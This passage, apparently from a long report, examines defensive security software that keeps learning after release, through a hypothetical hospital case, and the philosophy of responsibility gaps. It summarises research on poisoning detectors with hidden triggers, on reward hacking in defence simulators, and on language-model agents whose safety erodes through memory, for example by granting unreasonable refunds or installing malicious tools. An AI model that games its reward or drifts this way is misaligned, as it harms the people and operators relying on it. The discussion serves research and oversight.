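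More recent work suggests that attackers may need very little false data. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, implanted hidden triggers in attack-detection software by poisoning as little as 0.001% of its training data. The software still performed almost normally on clean traffic, so an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the triggers.

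Learning after release can make the damage from an attack last longer. According to *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, if an attacker gets a false label into the stored examples that a developer uses to prevent forgetting, the model trains on the bad example again at every update and the effect compounds. A developer who adds such a store therefore has to protect it.

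These recent findings concern software that only detects attacks. A defender that acts on a poisoned detector's alerts would inherit its errors, but it is unclear how much harm would follow. *Online AutoML* (2026), which tests poisoning on detection software that learns from live traffic, calls the security of such systems "sparsely studied". Field evidence is also lacking, as Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production that learned its response policy by reinforcement learning.

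### When the reward leaves something out

A defender can also learn badly from experience that nobody has manipulated. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a network defence policy that locks every account because its reward is misaligned, and so scores well despite being useless. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a learner earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

At the hospital, the reward might count the laboratory link as one interrupted service among many and include nothing for late blood results. With a penalty of 4.5 for isolating the link, isolation was the better response once more than 37.5% of the alerts were real. If someone had included the harm to patients and set the penalty at 9, the threshold would be 75%, and the defender would have kept waiting after the two spring intrusions, changing its response only after six in a row. With a penalty above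 12, the penalty for a missed intrusion, isolation would never be worthwhile.

People choose these numbers, often without much basis. The standard reward in Yawning Titan, a simulator that represents a network as simple linked points, takes away 10 points for isolating a machine, 8 for adding a decoy and 1 for restoring a machine, and gives half a point for doing nothing. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) find no clear justification for these values. They ran the most direct test so far of how the choice of reward affects a defender's conduct.

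They compared *dense* rewards, which give feedback at almost every step and often combine many penalties, with *sparse* rewards, which give feedback only in particular situations, such as when no machine is compromised. They tested five reward designs in Yawning Titan, on networks of 2 to 50 machines connected in a line, and four in MiniCAGE. They ran training 25 times for each design in each setting.

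Scores under different rewards are not comparable, so the researchers compared defenders by the number of compromised machines at each step. This count includes machines that the attacker took and lost again within the step, which the usual scoring misses. In the table, lower is better for compromised machines and server disruptions. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over all network sizes, for defenders that could also place decoys. The figures in brackets are for the worst 5% of results.

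| Reward | Compromised machines, Yawning Titan | Compromised machines, MiniCAGE | Critical server disruptions per MiniCAGE episode | Restores per MiniCAGE episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: bonus when the network is clean | 2.69 (2.87) | 1.29 (3.11) | 0.28 | 66 |
| Sparse: penalty for the worst outcome | 10.29 (10.90) | 2.77 (3.64) | 4.93 | 29 |
| Sparse: both bonus and penalty | 2.00 (2.16) | 1.35 (2.93) | 2.56 | 75 |
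| Dense: penalty per compromised machine | 6.29 (6.60) | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Dense: penalties for compromises and actions | 6.21 (6.52) | 1.41 (2.02) | 0.03 | 86 |

Defenders trained with a reward that only penalised the worst outcome did badly in both Yawning Titan, where that outcome is the loss of every machine, and MiniCAGE, where it is disruption of the critical server. As a defender improves, the worst outcome becomes rarer, so the defender has less to learn from. Defensive software in a hospital would have the same difficulty if it learned only from confirmed disasters.

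In Yawning Titan, the designs with a bonus for a clean network were clearly better on average and in the worst cases, and their advantage was greatest on the larger networks. The results in MiniCAGE were mixed. The bonus alone gave the fewest compromised machines on average and mostly confined the attacker to ordinary users' machines, but its worst cases were worse than those of the standard dense reward, and attackers disrupted the critical server about nine times as often. Bates and colleagues suggest that further tuning might fix this. They also acknowledge that sacrificing the machines around the server may be the best way to protect it, but consider that untenable on a real network. A hospital with one indispensable server might still accept that sacrifice.

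Bates and colleagues argue that defenders trained on sparse rewards can use disruptive actions sparingly even when the reward doesn't penalise them. One such action is restoring a machine, which on a real network would interrupt somebody's work. The claim held in MiniCAGE, with 66 restores per episode instead of 86. But in Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first and decoys were available, both reward designs with a bonus produced defenders that restored a machine at all 100 steps, compared with 81 under the most complex dense reward.

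Neither simulator offered isolation as an action in these experiments. A bonus for a clean network would probably encourage the hospital's defender to keep the gateway isolated indefinitely, since a disconnected gateway is hard to attack and the bonus doesn't depend on whether blood results arrive. A simpler reward avoids many arbitrary numbers, but someone still has to make it account for whether laboratory results get through.

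A buyer may not be able to tell from the documentation what the reward was. Rice and colleagues found that the CAGE 4 simulator deducts one point for every restore, a penalty missing from the reward tables in its instructions. This penalty made up 41.4% of the points that KEEP, one of the two leading CAGE 4 defenders, lost in the standard test. The simulator deducts the point even when it discards the restore order because the defender is still busy with an earlier action.

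### Faults that look like attacks

Suppose instead that nobody attacks the hospital in spring. A power supply in the gateway fails twice. Each time, the connection drops and returns, setting off the three alerts, and services go down. A tired technician marks both episodes as suspected intrusions. The defender records −12 both times and, from then on, isolates the gateway whenever it gets the same alerts.

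Defensive software can be expected to misread some events. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) lists false alerts, ordinary user traffic and routine equipment failures among the sources of noise in what a defender observes. Such noise can lead even a defender that has stopped learning to mistake a scan for an attack. If the defender is still learning, the mistake can also affect its later decisions.

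Random faults, unlike a staged campaign, are not chosen for their effect. Over hundreds of episodes, some of the errors they cause may cancel out, whereas an attacker can make every false lesson bias the defender in the same direction. But the hospital's defender changed its behavior after two episodes, which is far too few for errors to cancel out.

The defender ends up with the same two numbers in its table, −5.6 and −4.5, whether it learned from the real intrusions, the staged ones or the failing power supply. If the reward did not account for the patients, the −4.5 is wrong, but the table doesn't show that either. An investigator would have to find out what happened in spring and how the developer set the penalty for isolation.

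### Agents that learn from their own notes

A defender built on a language model might keep notes instead of a table of values. Experiments have found evidence that such agents can become less safe as they accumulate experience, though the agents tested were doing work other than defense.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent practise fixing software for three rounds and write down strategies from its earlier attempts. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% before the practice to 54.4% with the strategies in its input. The underlying model had not changed, and the strategies came from ordinary programming tasks.

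In another experiment, an agent handled simulated customer service for 100 rounds and was tested with ten queries every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. Ten queries per check is a small test, but the order of events resembles the hospital case, in which a new habit also followed one or two outcomes with strong feedback.

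Retraining the model itself reduced safety more gradually. Models that invented their own practice tasks and trained on them became steadily less safe over 200 training steps. The researchers report that safety declined even when the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how memory can cause drift without an attacker. The agent stores episodes that earned good feedback, then retrieves those that resemble its current situation as a guide. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for this problem, found that contaminated memories and biased user feedback both caused harm, and that removing the accumulated memory substantially reduced unsafe behaviour. This is partly good news for operators, because memories are easier to remove than a habit stored in a model's weights.

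An agent that finds its own tools gives attackers another way in. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised the refusal rate to 69%. At that rate, an agent defending a network would still install nearly a third of the malicious tools it found.

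These percentages can't be applied directly to network defence. Refusing to write harmful code is a different skill from deciding whether to isolate a gateway, and a defender rarely has customers who rate each decision. Newer models may also handle memories more carefully than those in the 2025 study, which are no longer current. The mechanism is more likely to apply, because a defender that keeps notes would also retrieve past episodes that resemble the present one. After a single staged intrusion, the hospital's agent might note that the gateway's alerts came before a break-in, and act on that note from then on.

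Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules helped only partly. In the coding experiment, the refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### What a test before release can establish

Tests of learned security software are often weak even when the policy stays the same. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers dated 2018 to 2025 for 11 methodological pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Two reviewers assessed each paper and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was unclear.

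| Pitfall | Papers fully affected | Papers partly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete description of the learning problem | 4 | 35 |
| Learning problem that misrepresents the security task | 17 | 6 |
| Hidden information treated as visible | 20 | 20 |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 |
| No study of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 |
| No evidence that training had settled | 28 | 19 |
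| No good reason given for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 |
| Unclear whether the learned policy caused the improvement | 15 | 18 |
| Oversimplified test environment | 12 | 15 |
| Assumptions that fail in real use | 10 | 9 |
| Changing conditions ignored | 23 | 13 |

Only seven of the papers are about autonomous cyber defence, so the counts describe the wider field. Still, ignoring variation between training runs is a serious problem for anyone relying on a test score. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times against the same simulated attacker, using a repaired version of its published training procedure and changing only the random seeds. The final scores ranged from −190 to −317, compared with about −191 for the published defender, so the same procedure can evidently produce defenders of very different quality.

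A developer can deal with this by testing the particular policy it intends to ship. Live learning removes that option. If π₀ is the policy at release, then each experience *e* produces the next policy through an update rule *U*:

πₜ₊₁ = *U*(πₜ, *e*ₜ)

A test before release measures π₀. The experience *e*ₜ depends on what attackers and users do, and also on πₜ, because the defender's choices determine which outcomes it sees. If the gateway raises 20 sets of alerts, each of them real or false, there are more than a million possible histories. With a two-action table, these histories lead to only two possible responses, but a neural network that controls a whole computer network has no such simple limit. Mavroudis and colleagues warn that learning in operation "will greatly increase assurance, trust and security challenges".

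Repeating the test every month would help, but a test could easily come at the wrong time. After the first spring intrusion, the hospital's defender would still have passed the January test because it still chose to wait. The customer service agent passed its checks for 50 rounds. A poisoned detector can pass indefinitely if nobody includes its trigger in the test.

A developer that offers live learning therefore has to test the update rule as well as the initial policy. It could run copies of the January defender through different simulations of the spring's events, some designed by people playing the attacker. It could then give each copy three alerts from a routine scan. At the hospital, two staged intrusions would be enough to reveal the problem. A larger system would need many more trials, and a real attacker could still expose it to a sequence of events that no tester had tried.

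## Whether learning after release leaves no one to blame

Suppose the developer tested the defender's update rule on every version of the spring its staff could think to simulate, and the hospital read the results before buying. The defender still cut off the laboratory in June, after a sequence of events that nobody had tested. The patient's family may well want to blame someone, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for some harms of this kind. Many later writers have tried to show where he went wrong.

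### Matthias's argument

Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over the conduct that caused it and could foresee that conduct.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use takes control and foresight away from both its developer and its operator.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
4. So some harms have no one to blame.

Matthias starts with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The manual describes what a machine will do in normal use, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for those results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. These expectations don't have to be written down. Everyone knows how candles normally behave, so someone who burns down a house with one is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

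A manual cannot list what a machine will learn after release. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, along with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to judge similar-looking ground later. The rover falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound, the code was correct, and the decision rested on experience the rover gathered on Mars. The hospital's defender works in much the same way, but it learns about gateways instead of terrain.

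His other examples are from everyday life. An office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but that doesn't guarantee a short wait for a particular person on a particular day. A robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the flat and injures a child.

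Matthias argues that reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it removes the distinction between training and use. Such a machine cannot learn without making errors, so its developer has to permit them. He does not expect people to give these machines up, and concludes that moral practice and the law will have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

The argument is still being made. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies it to AI agents that can hire people through online platforms. Krook argues that neither the developer nor the user who instructs the agent can predict what it will do, and that the law does not treat the agent as a person.

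### Sparrow's weapons

Matthias says little about why the machine itself cannot take the blame. Sparrow (2007) explains why in *Killer Robots* and gives a reason to care. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who should stand trial.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong target, and a machine that learns from experience may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Sparrow argues that the aircraft can't be blamed either, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires someone who can suffer in a way that others would take seriously.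 Docking a machine's wages or switching it off would therefore not count as punishment.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control them but do not understand enough to bear the blame themselves. Holding the commander responsible for the deaths would be unfair, but holding no one responsible would wrong the victims, whose relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the people it kills.

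The patient's family has a similar claim to an answer, even though a hospital isn't fighting a war. It is less clear whether the rest of Sparrow's argument applies. He says existing weapons are still like long-range artillery, where the person who fires accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. His argument is about machines with something closer to goals of their own. Defensive software that picks the higher of two numbers is far from that, and he says that when a thing with little autonomy causes harm, any responsibility lies with whoever deployed it.

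### Blaming the software

In experiments cited in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022), participants blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Lima and colleagues worry that software that explains its decisions will attract even more blame and draw attention away from its developers.

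These experiments show how people react, not whether the reaction is justified. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, points out that feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine responsible. Dogs feel pain, but nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. The chapter leaves open whether machines could ever be responsible. The third premise seems to hold for any defensive software a hospital could buy now, so the serious objections are to the other two.

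### Tracing blame back to the release

One objection is that a person can deserve blame without having control at the moment of harm. The handbook chapter gives the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure. According to the chapter, she is still responsible because she knew a seizure might come, weighed that risk against her wish to drive, and got into the car. Philosophers call this *tracing* because it follows the blame back to an earlier decision the person controlled.

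The hospital and the software's developer both made decisions of that kind. In January the hospital chose defensive software that would keep learning on a live network. The developer had already set the learning rate and the penalty for isolating a machine.

Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. That is doubtful for network defence, because periodic retraining, with a test before each installation, is an alternative that worked well in the Vanderbilt simulations. A hospital that chose live learning anyway would have to explain why it needed the extra speed.

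His other point is harder to dismiss: selling a risky lift and making an executive miss a meeting are different things to be blamed for, and tracing has to get from the first to the second. Sparrow and the handbook chapter reach opposite verdicts on the same example, which shows how much depends on this step. Sparrow thinks it is problematic to hold a commander responsible for a child soldier's killings, because the commander did not control the child. The chapter says that most people would hold the commander responsible, and asks why autonomous weapons should be any different.

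The chapter is probably right about the officer, but perhaps for a reason that does not help its case. Tracing leads back to the decision to send a child into battle, which is already seriously blameworthy. Driving with a known risk of seizures is also at least questionable. Installing a defender in a hospital may not be wrong or even questionable. If the hospital checked carefully and its patients were safer with the defender than without it, tracing leads back to a sensible decision, so there is no blame to pass on to June.

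### How much anyone has to foresee

The handbook chapter also disputes the claim about foresight. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon does not know when or where it will kill civilians, but knows that such weapons can. According to the chapter, that knowledge is enough to blame the commander, and a commander who lacks it should have it.

Foresight comes in degrees, and in the hospital case it is possible to spell them out:

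- The defender might do some harm.
- It might isolate a machine that patients depend on.
- It might start isolating the laboratory gateway after a couple of real intrusions there.
- It would isolate the gateway in June, because of a routine scan.

The first of these can't be enough for blame, because everybody knows it about almost any machine. If blame required the last, which nobody could have known in January, hardly anyone would deserve blame for any accident, with or without software. The dispute is about the middle two, and both could have been discovered. The hospital could have asked which actions the defender could take, and on which machines. The developer could have found the change of response with a few lines of arithmetic.

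Matthias would object that knowing how often a machine fails is different from knowing what it will do. He writes that if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that does not rule out errors and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". But knowing the risk is enough for people to blame one another. They blame a drunk driver for a crash, although most drunk journeys do not end in one and the driver could not have known which would.

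Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, take the more radical view that developers must be responsible for everything their neural network does or for nothing, because nobody can sort its outputs into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones. A network starts from random numbers, trains on randomly drawn batches of data, and settles into one of a vast number of possible solutions, and the data it meets keeps changing after release. They also argue that human brains are at least as opaque and that people cannot sort the consequences of their own actions either. If so, neural networks have created no special gap in responsibility, and the problem lies with the ordinary notion of responsibility.

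Much of this depends on how they define "foreseeable". They count an event as foreseeable if most people would give it a high probability. By that test the epileptic driver's crash was not foreseeable, because most of her journeys would have ended safely. The same is true of almost any other accident that results from running a small risk. If foreseeing something instead means recognising a real possibility and having a reason to guard against it, developers can often distinguish foreseeable harms from unforeseeable ones. The hospital's developer had far more reason to expect the software to isolate machines wrongly than to expect a leak of patient records.

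Some cases may survive this objection, since the handbook chapter accepts that there can be a gap when the consequences really are unforeseeable. How often that happens depends partly on how much the software can do. Software that chooses among five actions can isolate a machine when its developer doesn't expect it to, but it can't take an action outside those five. A language-model agent that writes its own commands has no such fixed list, and its developer may fail to foresee even the kind of harm it causes. A hospital that wants to know what it is accepting would do well to ask for a list of the actions the software can take.

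### Software as a tool

Lima and colleagues describe a simpler position, that even the most complex self-learning algorithm is a human tool. On this view, its actions amount to the decisions of its designers and users, so they remain responsible. An advantage of this position is that it stops people from avoiding blame by pointing to the software.

Calling the defender a tool leaves open whether the hospital or the developer is responsible for harm it causes. Matthias gives the example of a candle, which is also a tool. When a candle causes a fire, people decide whether its user or its maker is responsible by asking whether it behaved as everyone expected. Calling the defender a tool also doesn't show that either the hospital or the developer was at fault, since careful people sometimes do harm with good tools.

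A related proposal is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. Lima and colleagues quote Champagne and Tonkens, who suggest that a "person of sufficiently high standing" could do this for military robots, and mention carmakers that have pledged to take responsibility for accidents their automated cars cause. Søgaard and Stamatiou discuss the idea that developers who profit from a network's successes should answer for its mistakes. These are good reasons for a company to pay and to explain itself. Sparrow's officer would also be less of a victim if the officer had volunteered. But accepting responsibility in advance does not supply the fault that blame requires, because it does not make a careful decision careless.

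### Doubts about the gap itself

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that learning machines create a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning as follows. If responsibility can be traced to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, and the machine is not an appropriate target for blame either, then the demand to blame someone was misplaced.

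Matthias could reply that this only describes the gap again. The family's demand may be misplaced because nobody meets the conditions for blame. But people set things up so that nobody would, and the family can reasonably object to that in a way they could not object to a lightning strike.

Tigard also points out that people often cannot give adequate reasons for their own decisions, for example because of implicit bias, and that others demand answers from them anyway. *Find the Gap* agrees that lapses of knowledge and control are routine among humans, so they cannot by themselves remove responsibility. But it criticizes Tigard for not explaining what justifies holding people responsible despite these lapses. Its own justification is that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. That would support blaming a developer who could have tested its update rule and didn't bother,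 since blame might get the test done next time. It offers much less support for blaming a developer who had already run every known test.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, the philosopher Peter Königs proposes a more optimistic view, on which autonomous machines may create gaps but the gaps need not trouble anyone. Søgaard and Stamatiou report that he also holds that a gap can arise only when the harm did not come from carelessness or malice. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap which bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity which bothers nobody. This reply seems to clarify the word "gap" more than the hospital case. It is more useful to ask what would be lost if the family had no one to blame.

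The handbook chapter considers two things blame is supposed to achieve, prevention and respect for the victim. It notes that a programmer can often repair a system without anyone being punished, and that people can show respect in other ways, as they do at a funeral. The argument about respect is fair but limited, because Sparrow's grieving relatives want to know who decided and why, which a ceremony will not tell them. The argument about prevention is weaker, because a developer that expects no consequences may lack the motivation to make the repair.

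Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, offer what looks like the most useful alternative. They agree with Tigard that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either a harm is blameless, or the blame is indirect and belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They say people should worry instead about a machine that exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable, which they call a *control gap*. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) describes this gap as a mismatch between the control an agent has and the control it morally ought to have, and proposes a duty to prevent it. The paper lists four remedies: machines that are themselves moral agents, meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control.

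The hospital's control gap began in January, when it let live learning change how the software responded on a machine that carries blood results, with nobody in a position to stop a wrong change. The gap would have existed even if no one had later been hurt. A hospital can look for a control gap before it buys the software, which is better than waiting for harm and then arguing about blame.

It does not settle the disagreement with Matthias, however. If the hospital had met the standard and the risk was acceptable, but the patient was harmed anyway, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the harm blameless and Matthias would call it a responsibility gap. Both sides think nobody deserves blame. They differ over whether blame ever seemed due, which depends on whether the June harm is more like a lightning strike or something a person did.

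### Four versions of the hospital case

In every version below, the blood results are late and the patient suffers as a result. The versions differ in how the defender came to isolate the gateway.

The last version replaces the software with a trained guard dog, which the hospital keeps at a side gate. Couriers bring the laboratory's results through this gate on paper. In January the dog only watches the couriers. In spring, two burglars come through the gate in couriers' jackets. In June the dog refuses to let a real courier in.

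| Version | What changed between January and June | What test would have shown the June response | Where blame most plausibly falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy that always isolates on three alerts | Nothing | Giving the defender three alerts in January | Hospital or developer, if they failed to check what the gateway carries |
| Faulty developer update | The developer sent a new version in May | Giving the new version three alerts in May | Developer |
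| Live learning | The policy, after two intrusions | Putting a copy through two intrusions, then three alerts | Disputed |
| Guard dog | The dog's habits, after two burglaries | None needed, since people know that dogs become wary | Whoever kept a dog at a gate that couriers use |

With both the frozen policy and the faulty update, someone could have seen the response before it hurt anyone, but that person may still be blameless. For example, the hospital might have known exactly what the defender would do and decided, with good reason, that intruders were the greater danger.

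The hospital dog poses a problem for Matthias's argument. It learns on the job, nobody can know what it is thinking, it acts without permission, and it can't sensibly be blamed. Every premise about the machine seems true of the dog, yet people would not usually conclude that no one could be to blame. They would ask why the hospital put it there. So learning after release cannot be enough by itself to leave no one to blame.

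His candle example suggests an answer. People have kept dogs for so long that everyone knows roughly how they behave, including that a dog may turn on visitors after a bad experience. Nobody yet has that kind of knowledge about defensive software that learns. If this explains the difference, the gap should shrink as organisations gain experience and share it. It may shrink slowly, because software changes much more from one generation to the next than dogs do.

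### What live learning adds

A defender with a frozen policy can act without approval, and if its policy is a large neural network, nobody can tell from the network why it acted. Autonomy and opacity therefore do not distinguish a defender that keeps learning after release. Most of the facts that Søgaard and Stamatiou rely on concern training, so they apply equally to a spam filter that never changes after release. One of Matthias's examples, software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, does not need live learning either. Its designers accepted false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and that limitation was known beforehand.

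Live learning adds a gap between the policy that someone tested and the one that later acts. The hospital accepted both a defender that waited and a procedure for changing it, and the procedure is much harder to judge than the waiting behavior. This is the strongest part of Matthias's argument.

He adds that part of the developer's control passes to the environment. On a hospital network, the environment includes attackers. If intruders staged the spring break-ins to make the defender cut off the laboratory, they meant to do harm and deserve the blame, even if the police never find them. The handbook chapter compares this to stepping in chewing gum that somebody unknown dropped. Not knowing whom to blame is a different problem from there being no one to blame. The failing power supply is a better candidate for a real gap, although the investigator would still want to talk to whoever marked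 the faults as intrusions.

Live learning makes a defender's conduct harder to predict at release, but checking what it has learned can restore some of that foresight. In January no one could say what the defender would do in June. After the first spring intrusion, anyone who looked at the defender's table could see that one more intrusion would reverse its choice. The hospital can be blamed for not looking, provided the developer made the numbers visible and explained what they meant. A large neural network has nothing so easy to read, so the hospital would have to rely on repeated tests.

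### Two hospitals

One of the two remaining disagreements is about how specific foresight has to be for someone to be blamed. Matthias holds that statistical knowledge of a machine's errors is not enough, while the handbook chapter holds that it is enough to know the kind of accident that may happen. The chapter's position is more convincing, because Matthias's standard would also excuse a drunk driver. But his argument still applies when defensive software does a kind of harm that no careful person had thought of.

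Another question is whether accepting an unpredictable risk is enough to make someone blameworthy for the harm that results. Suppose two hospitals install the same adaptive defensive software on the same day after the same checks. One has two intrusions in spring, and its software adapts to them and cuts off the laboratory in June, which leads to a patient's injury. The other has no intrusions, and its laboratory stays connected. If the blame is for accepting the risk, both hospitals deserve the same amount. If it is for the injury, only the first deserves any, even though the hospitals differ only in whether intruders attacked them.

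The handbook chapter holds that people who take a risk are responsible for it and may be punished if the harm occurs, so it would accept the second result. Sparrow would find it unfair to punish anyone for a choice they did not control. Everyday practice tends to fit the chapter's view when the people involved were careless. For example, people treat a reckless driver who hits someone more harshly than one who gets home safely. Everyday practice gives much less support for blaming a hospital that took every reasonable precaution.

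## What goes missing when several parties share responsibility

Even if neither hospital deserves blame, the patient injured at the first one can still ask why her blood results stopped, and perhaps nobody there can tell her. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate Matthias started has concentrated on blame and neglected other kinds of responsibility that can also go missing. They add that the problem is older than learning machines, because bureaucracies and large companies could already cause harm for which no single person was to blame.

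### Four gaps

*Culpability* means deserving blame for wrongdoing because of what one intended, knew or controlled. The culpability gap is the one Matthias described, in which everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In June the developer can say it never heard about the spring intrusions, and the hospital can say it did not know that two of them would reverse the defender's response.

*Moral accountability* is the duty, in some circumstances, to explain our reasons and actions to one another. It covers ordinary questions between colleagues, even when no one suspects wrongdoing. Suppose a doctor rings the hospital's security desk in June to ask why the results have stopped. The analyst on shift can see that isolating the gateway scored −4.5 and waiting scored −5.6, but she can't explain the scores unless she knows what happened in spring.

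*Public accountability* is the duty of public bodies to explain their actions to a public forum, which is Bovens's relation applied to government. If the hospital is public, a regulator can summon its managers. But an engineer at a private company set the penalty for isolation at 4.5, and so decided how bad it is to cut off a laboratory compared with missing an intruder. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar shift in public administration, where discretion has moved from officials who met citizens to programmers and data analysts, often at contractors that do not answer to voters.

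*Active responsibility* is the forward-looking duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm. People can fail in this duty in two ways. They may not realise that it is theirs. For example, the developer's engineers may regard blood results as the hospital's business, while the hospital assumes that the engineers have taken hospitals into account. Or they may know their duty but lack the skill or backing to carry it out, like a security manager who ought to check the defender's table every month but never learned to read it. This gap can exist before anyone is hurt.

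Closing one gap can leave the others open. If an insurer paid the patient, the patient would still have no explanation, and the defender would still isolate the gateway after three alerts. In the version with the failing power supply, the hospital might discipline the technician who marked the faults as intrusions. That might be fair, but the software's penalty value would still be 4.5 for this hospital and the developer's other customers.

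The gaps also affect each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to take care, so a gap in culpability can weaken active responsibility. They accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and even acceptable. Simpson and Müller, whom they discuss, go further and compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. On this view, society can accept such failures if they are as rare as technology allows and the risk to each person is as low as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. That seems right for defensive software that learns on a live network, though the objection will weaken as standards develop.

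### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit. One is the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of assigning moral responsibility for an outcome that many people helped to cause. The others are that developers can dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, that people can blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and that companies can own software without being liable for it. Software that learns after deployment gives developers a new version of the bug excuse, because they can say that it learned the behaviour by itself.

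Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that a technician who quickly typed a wrong series of commands could make the machine deliver a dose while reporting that it had delivered none, and the technician would then give another. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to tell which individuals were responsible.

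The hospital case involves at least four parties: the developer, the hospital, the analyst on shift and the spring attackers. Jiang and Naumov (2025) offer one way to sort them in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. They count a party as responsible for an outcome only if it had an action that was certain to prevent that outcome, whatever the others did. They call it a responsibility gap when no party passes this test, and *diffusion* of responsibility when several do.

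| Party | What it could have done | Would that have guaranteed that the defender left the gateway connected in June? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Leave isolation out of the defender's actions | Yes |
| Hospital | Forbid the defender to isolate the gateway | Yes, if the product has such a setting |
| Analyst on shift | Object in June | Only if she had time and the defender had to obey |
| Spring attackers | Stay away | No, because other intruders might have come |

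The hospital case counts as diffusion under this test, since both the developer and the hospital could have prevented the harm. Jiang and Naumov warn that diffusion often leads to a "circle of blame". Here, the developer can say that the hospital should have protected the gateway, and the hospital can say that the developer should never have sold it software that could isolate one. However, the test is a poor guide to blame because it leaves out what each party could foresee and treats the attackers as not responsible, though they may be the only people who meant any harm.

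*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a related idea that is more useful to an investigator. In its example, two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill all the fish in a river. Factory A decides first and dumps its pollutant. A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because factory B might have dumped anyway, and B cannot save them once A has dumped. Neither factory is therefore responsible by the original test. If A had held back, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if it killed them. A is therefore responsible for nobody being responsible for the deaths, which the paper calls *second-order responsibility*.

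They give a more familiar example from academic conferences. A reviewer who doesn't review an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review. If nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, the chair is responsible for leaving no one accountable for it. At the hospital, perhaps nobody had the job of checking the defender's table after the first spring intrusion. If so, an investigator can ask who should have assigned that job.

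Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* parties each act once, in a fixed order, and a bad outcome follows, at least one of them is responsible at some level no higher than *n*. Organisations act more than once, so the proof does not apply to them exactly. A victim's family may also find little comfort in knowing that someone is responsible at the third or fourth level.

### The Accountability Horizon

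Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that for some combinations of people and autonomous software, no division of responsibility among individuals can be legitimate. They require a legitimate division to satisfy four axioms:

1. *Attributability*: a party has a share only if its action made a causal difference to the outcome.
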